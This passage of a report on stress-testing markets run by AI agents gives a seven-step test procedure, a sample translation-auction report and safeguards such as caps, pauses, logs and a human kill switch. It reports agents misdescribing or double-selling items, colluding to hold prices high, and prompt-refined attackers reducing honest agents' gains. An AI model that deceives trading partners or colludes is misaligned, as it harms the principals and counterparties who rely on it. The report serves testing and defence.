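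Varying the agents' timing helped more. When each agent acted on its own schedule instead of every four minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%. An operator should therefore check whether agents act differently, because agents from different vendors may still act alike.

### Seven steps

No published study runs the whole procedure below. The order of the steps and the descriptions of a bad result are this report's synthesis, and the last column gives the basis for each step.

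| Step | Measure | Bad result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix a benchmark from known costs and values | Share of possible gains that scripted honest bidders realise | They miss gains the rules should allow | Published practice |
| 2. Run honest AI agents | Share of possible gains realised | Less than a simple fixed price would achieve | Published practice |
| 3. Let one agent search for a profitable misreport | Its gain from misreporting | A repeatable gain under a rule meant to be truthful | Attacks published; systematic search is a synthesis |
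| 4. Let a group search together | Price above the competitive level | The price stays high | Collusion tests published; wider search is a synthesis |
| 5. Replace models and mix vendors | Gap between principals with strong and weak agents | The weaker agent's principal regularly loses | Published practice |
| 6. Add load and shocks | Share of gains realised; share of requests accepted | The market stalls or doesn't recover | Published for financial trading; a synthesis for services |
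| 7. Repeat with small real stakes | All four market measures | Results fall outside the simulated range | One published pilot; its place here is a synthesis |

**The benchmark must count both sides' gains.** Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, tested two rules meant to protect buyers in a simulated hotel market. With a scripted seller that maximised its profit, the rules gave buyers 44 more but cost the seller 68.5, a total loss of 24.5. With a scripted seller that forced buyers to take extras worth less than they cost, buyers again gained 44, but the total rose by 18.7. An operator that measured only the buyers' gain couldn't have told these cases apart. (Bansal and colleagues' marketplace, from an earlier section, also has welfare baselines for such comparisons.)

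In step 2, the operator shouldn't measure success by completed deals. Under ordinary instructions, Wang and colleagues' platform recorded 86% of agreed deals as completed. The figure fell to 70% when the researchers assumed that buyers who inspected an item would notice and refuse it if it was missing or worse than described.

Step 3 needs an agent that really tries to cheat. When Wang and colleagues told agents to exploit other traders, the share of GPT-5.4's agreed sales that went through with an item that was missing or worse than described rose from 14% to 55%. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.5 made fewer attempts to misdescribe items or sell ones it didn't own than it had under ordinary instructions. An operator who used only GPT-5.5 for this step might think a rule was sound when the model had just made few attempts to exploit it. The operator should also have an ordinary program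 try every possible bid. Under a first-price rule, for example, this would soon show that A gains by bidding above its cost.

An operator can also improve the searching agent between rounds. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes attackers whose prompts went through six versions. The attackers reduced honest agents' utility by 13.3% without making the market collapse.

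In step 4, the group should be free to exchange messages, divide up jobs or bid under extra names. The collusion tests in the previous section can help explain a high price, but the operator should record the price even without an explanation.

Wang and colleagues provide a good method for step 5. They ran a market of 20 agents for 30 simulated days, saved it, and changed the model behind the agents in separate copies. The agents kept their belongings and trading history, so the copies differed only in the model and the instructions being tested.

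Step 6 should include pressure on principals as well as heavy traffic. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes tests with higher platform fees, a price war and financial distress. In Wang and colleagues' market, adding sales targets and deadlines raised the number of agreed deals by 32% and attempts to promise an item twice by 51%.

Step 7 is based on Project Deal, Anthropic's pilot. With real goods, the operator no longer knows everyone's true costs and values, so it has to ask participants. It shouldn't rely on satisfaction surveys to find the gap between strong and weak agents, because the people with weaker agents in the pilot didn't notice it. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both agents were Opus, though the goods in the two groups may have differed.

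### A sample report

Suppose an operator tests the second-price auction on 100 copies of the firm's translation job. The possible gain is 60 per job. If B wins instead of A, the gain is 45, or 75% of what is possible. Step 2 compares the auction with a fixed price of 60 and a random draw between A and B, which realises 87.5% of the possible gain on average.

| Test | What happens | Result | Verdict |
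|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scripted honest bidders | A wins all 100 jobs at 55 | Gain of 60, or 100% | Pass |
| 2. Honest AI agents | A overbids on 20 jobs and loses them to B | Average gain of 57, or 95% | Pass |
| 3. A searches alone | No bid earns more than its true cost | Gain from misreporting: 0 | Pass |
| 4. A and B search together | B learns to bid 70 | Price 15 above the competitive level | Fail |
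| 5. A gets a stronger model | A wins all 100 jobs | A earns 15 per job instead of 12 | Investigate |
| 6. All 100 jobs arrive at once | A wins 40, B wins 40, and 20 get no bid in time | Average gain of 42, or 70% | Fail |

The share of gains realised doesn't reveal the failure in step 4, because A still does the work. A maximum price would limit the overcharge, but the operator would then have to repeat the earlier steps to see how many jobs go undone. Step 6 shows that the market needs a limit on messages or a longer deadline. The operator should fix both problems before starting step 7.

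### How far simulated results carry over

If a program finds a profitable misreport under the exact rules the operator plans to use, real agents can probably use it too, but if it finds none, a more capable agent still might. Figures such as 95% are the findings least likely to hold once the market opens, because they depend on the models, the prompts and software details unrelated to the market.

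In Zhu and Chang's first results, the two buyer-protection rules seemed to raise the total gain with all three sizes of an old model, Qwen2.5. But agents under the rules had also used a different form for offers and a different way of choosing. When Zhu and Chang gave all agents the same form and procedure, the estimated benefit of the rules fell from 87.4 to 7.2 for the smallest model, from 35.0 to −13.9 for the middle one, and from 28.8 to 23.8 for the largest.

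They then repeated the four most favourable cases, and the average benefit fell from 229 to 37.6, with a margin of error that included zero. A seller told to pursue profit harder also earned less than one with the standard prompt, though they tried this with only three types of buyer. They therefore called their original result "Invalid" and the corrected one "Inconclusive". They suggest four checks before anyone draws conclusions about a rule:

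- Sellers respond to the incentives they are supposed to have.
- Only the rule being tested differs between the groups.
- The result survives repeated runs.
- The accounts include buyers, sellers and deals that didn't happen.

Two simulations can also both be called double auctions but have different trading rules. Struski and colleagues saw partial movement towards the competitive price, while a 2024 study by Jia and Yuan had found none. The studies used different models, but Struski and colleagues also rejected any offer that didn't improve on the best one standing, whereas Jia and Yuan recorded every offer. Struski and colleagues ended each round after 300 turns, so the GPT-5.4 agents might have made more trades with more time.

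Tests with identical agents probably exaggerate how similar real agents will be. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. Simulations can also be too reassuring, because they include only the attacks someone thought of. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI agents in finance, recommends using simulations to generate hypotheses and stress cases. That is a sensible limit on what an operator should claim from steps 1 to 6.

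Operators can't yet rely on developers' own tests to fill the gap. Anderson found that the system cards published with new models contained only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation: Vending-Bench's arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Open test markets exist, but without an agreed standard, scores from different markets are hard to compare.

### Limits once the market is live

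Since no test will find every problem, the operator also needs limits that still work when an agent behaves unexpectedly. These limits should run in ordinary software, outside the agents. Wang and Saxena cite two examples from financial markets. A US rule makes brokers block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and an EU rule requires algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

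**Spending and message caps** should apply to each owner, so that owners can't raise them by creating extra identities. A hundred agents that each check a queue 30 times a second send 3,000 requests a second. If each agent is limited to one check a minute, they send fewer than two requests a second. The operator can also tell agents when to expect an answer, so they have less reason to keep checking.

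**A pause needs the right trigger and the right response.** In Wang and Saxena's simulations, the pause that US exchanges use for large stocks didn't start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline, because it compares the price with a five-minute average, which was falling too. Rules that froze orders after a sudden shock without querying the model, combined with hard loss limits, prevented the crashes but raised a few false alarms per calm hour. With a loss limit that sold the agent's holdings, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each sale pushed other agents over their limits. In the translation market, a pause should therefore stop new awards but let A finish the jobs it has already won.

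**Settlement should be reversible for a fixed period.** The operator can hold the firm's payment until the translation passes a check or the period ends. Blockchain payments are final, so the operator has to hold the money before sending it. This delays payment to honest providers. A dishonest buyer could also copy the translation and then demand a refund, so a refund should require evidence of a fault. The operator should also reserve a provider's time as soon as the provider wins a job. Wang and colleagues' platform didn't reserve items, so sellers could promise the same item twice.

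**Logs** should contain every offer, message, payment and model version, along with the state of the market at regular intervals. The operator can then rerun an incident with one thing changed, as in step 5. The logs contain confidential bids, so the operator should limit who can read them.

Finally, a named person must be able to stop all trading at any time, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a way to shut off their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures. The person's pay shouldn't depend on trading volume, and they should practise stopping all trading before the market opens. Trading must still pause automatically first, because a crash can be over before anyone reads the alert.
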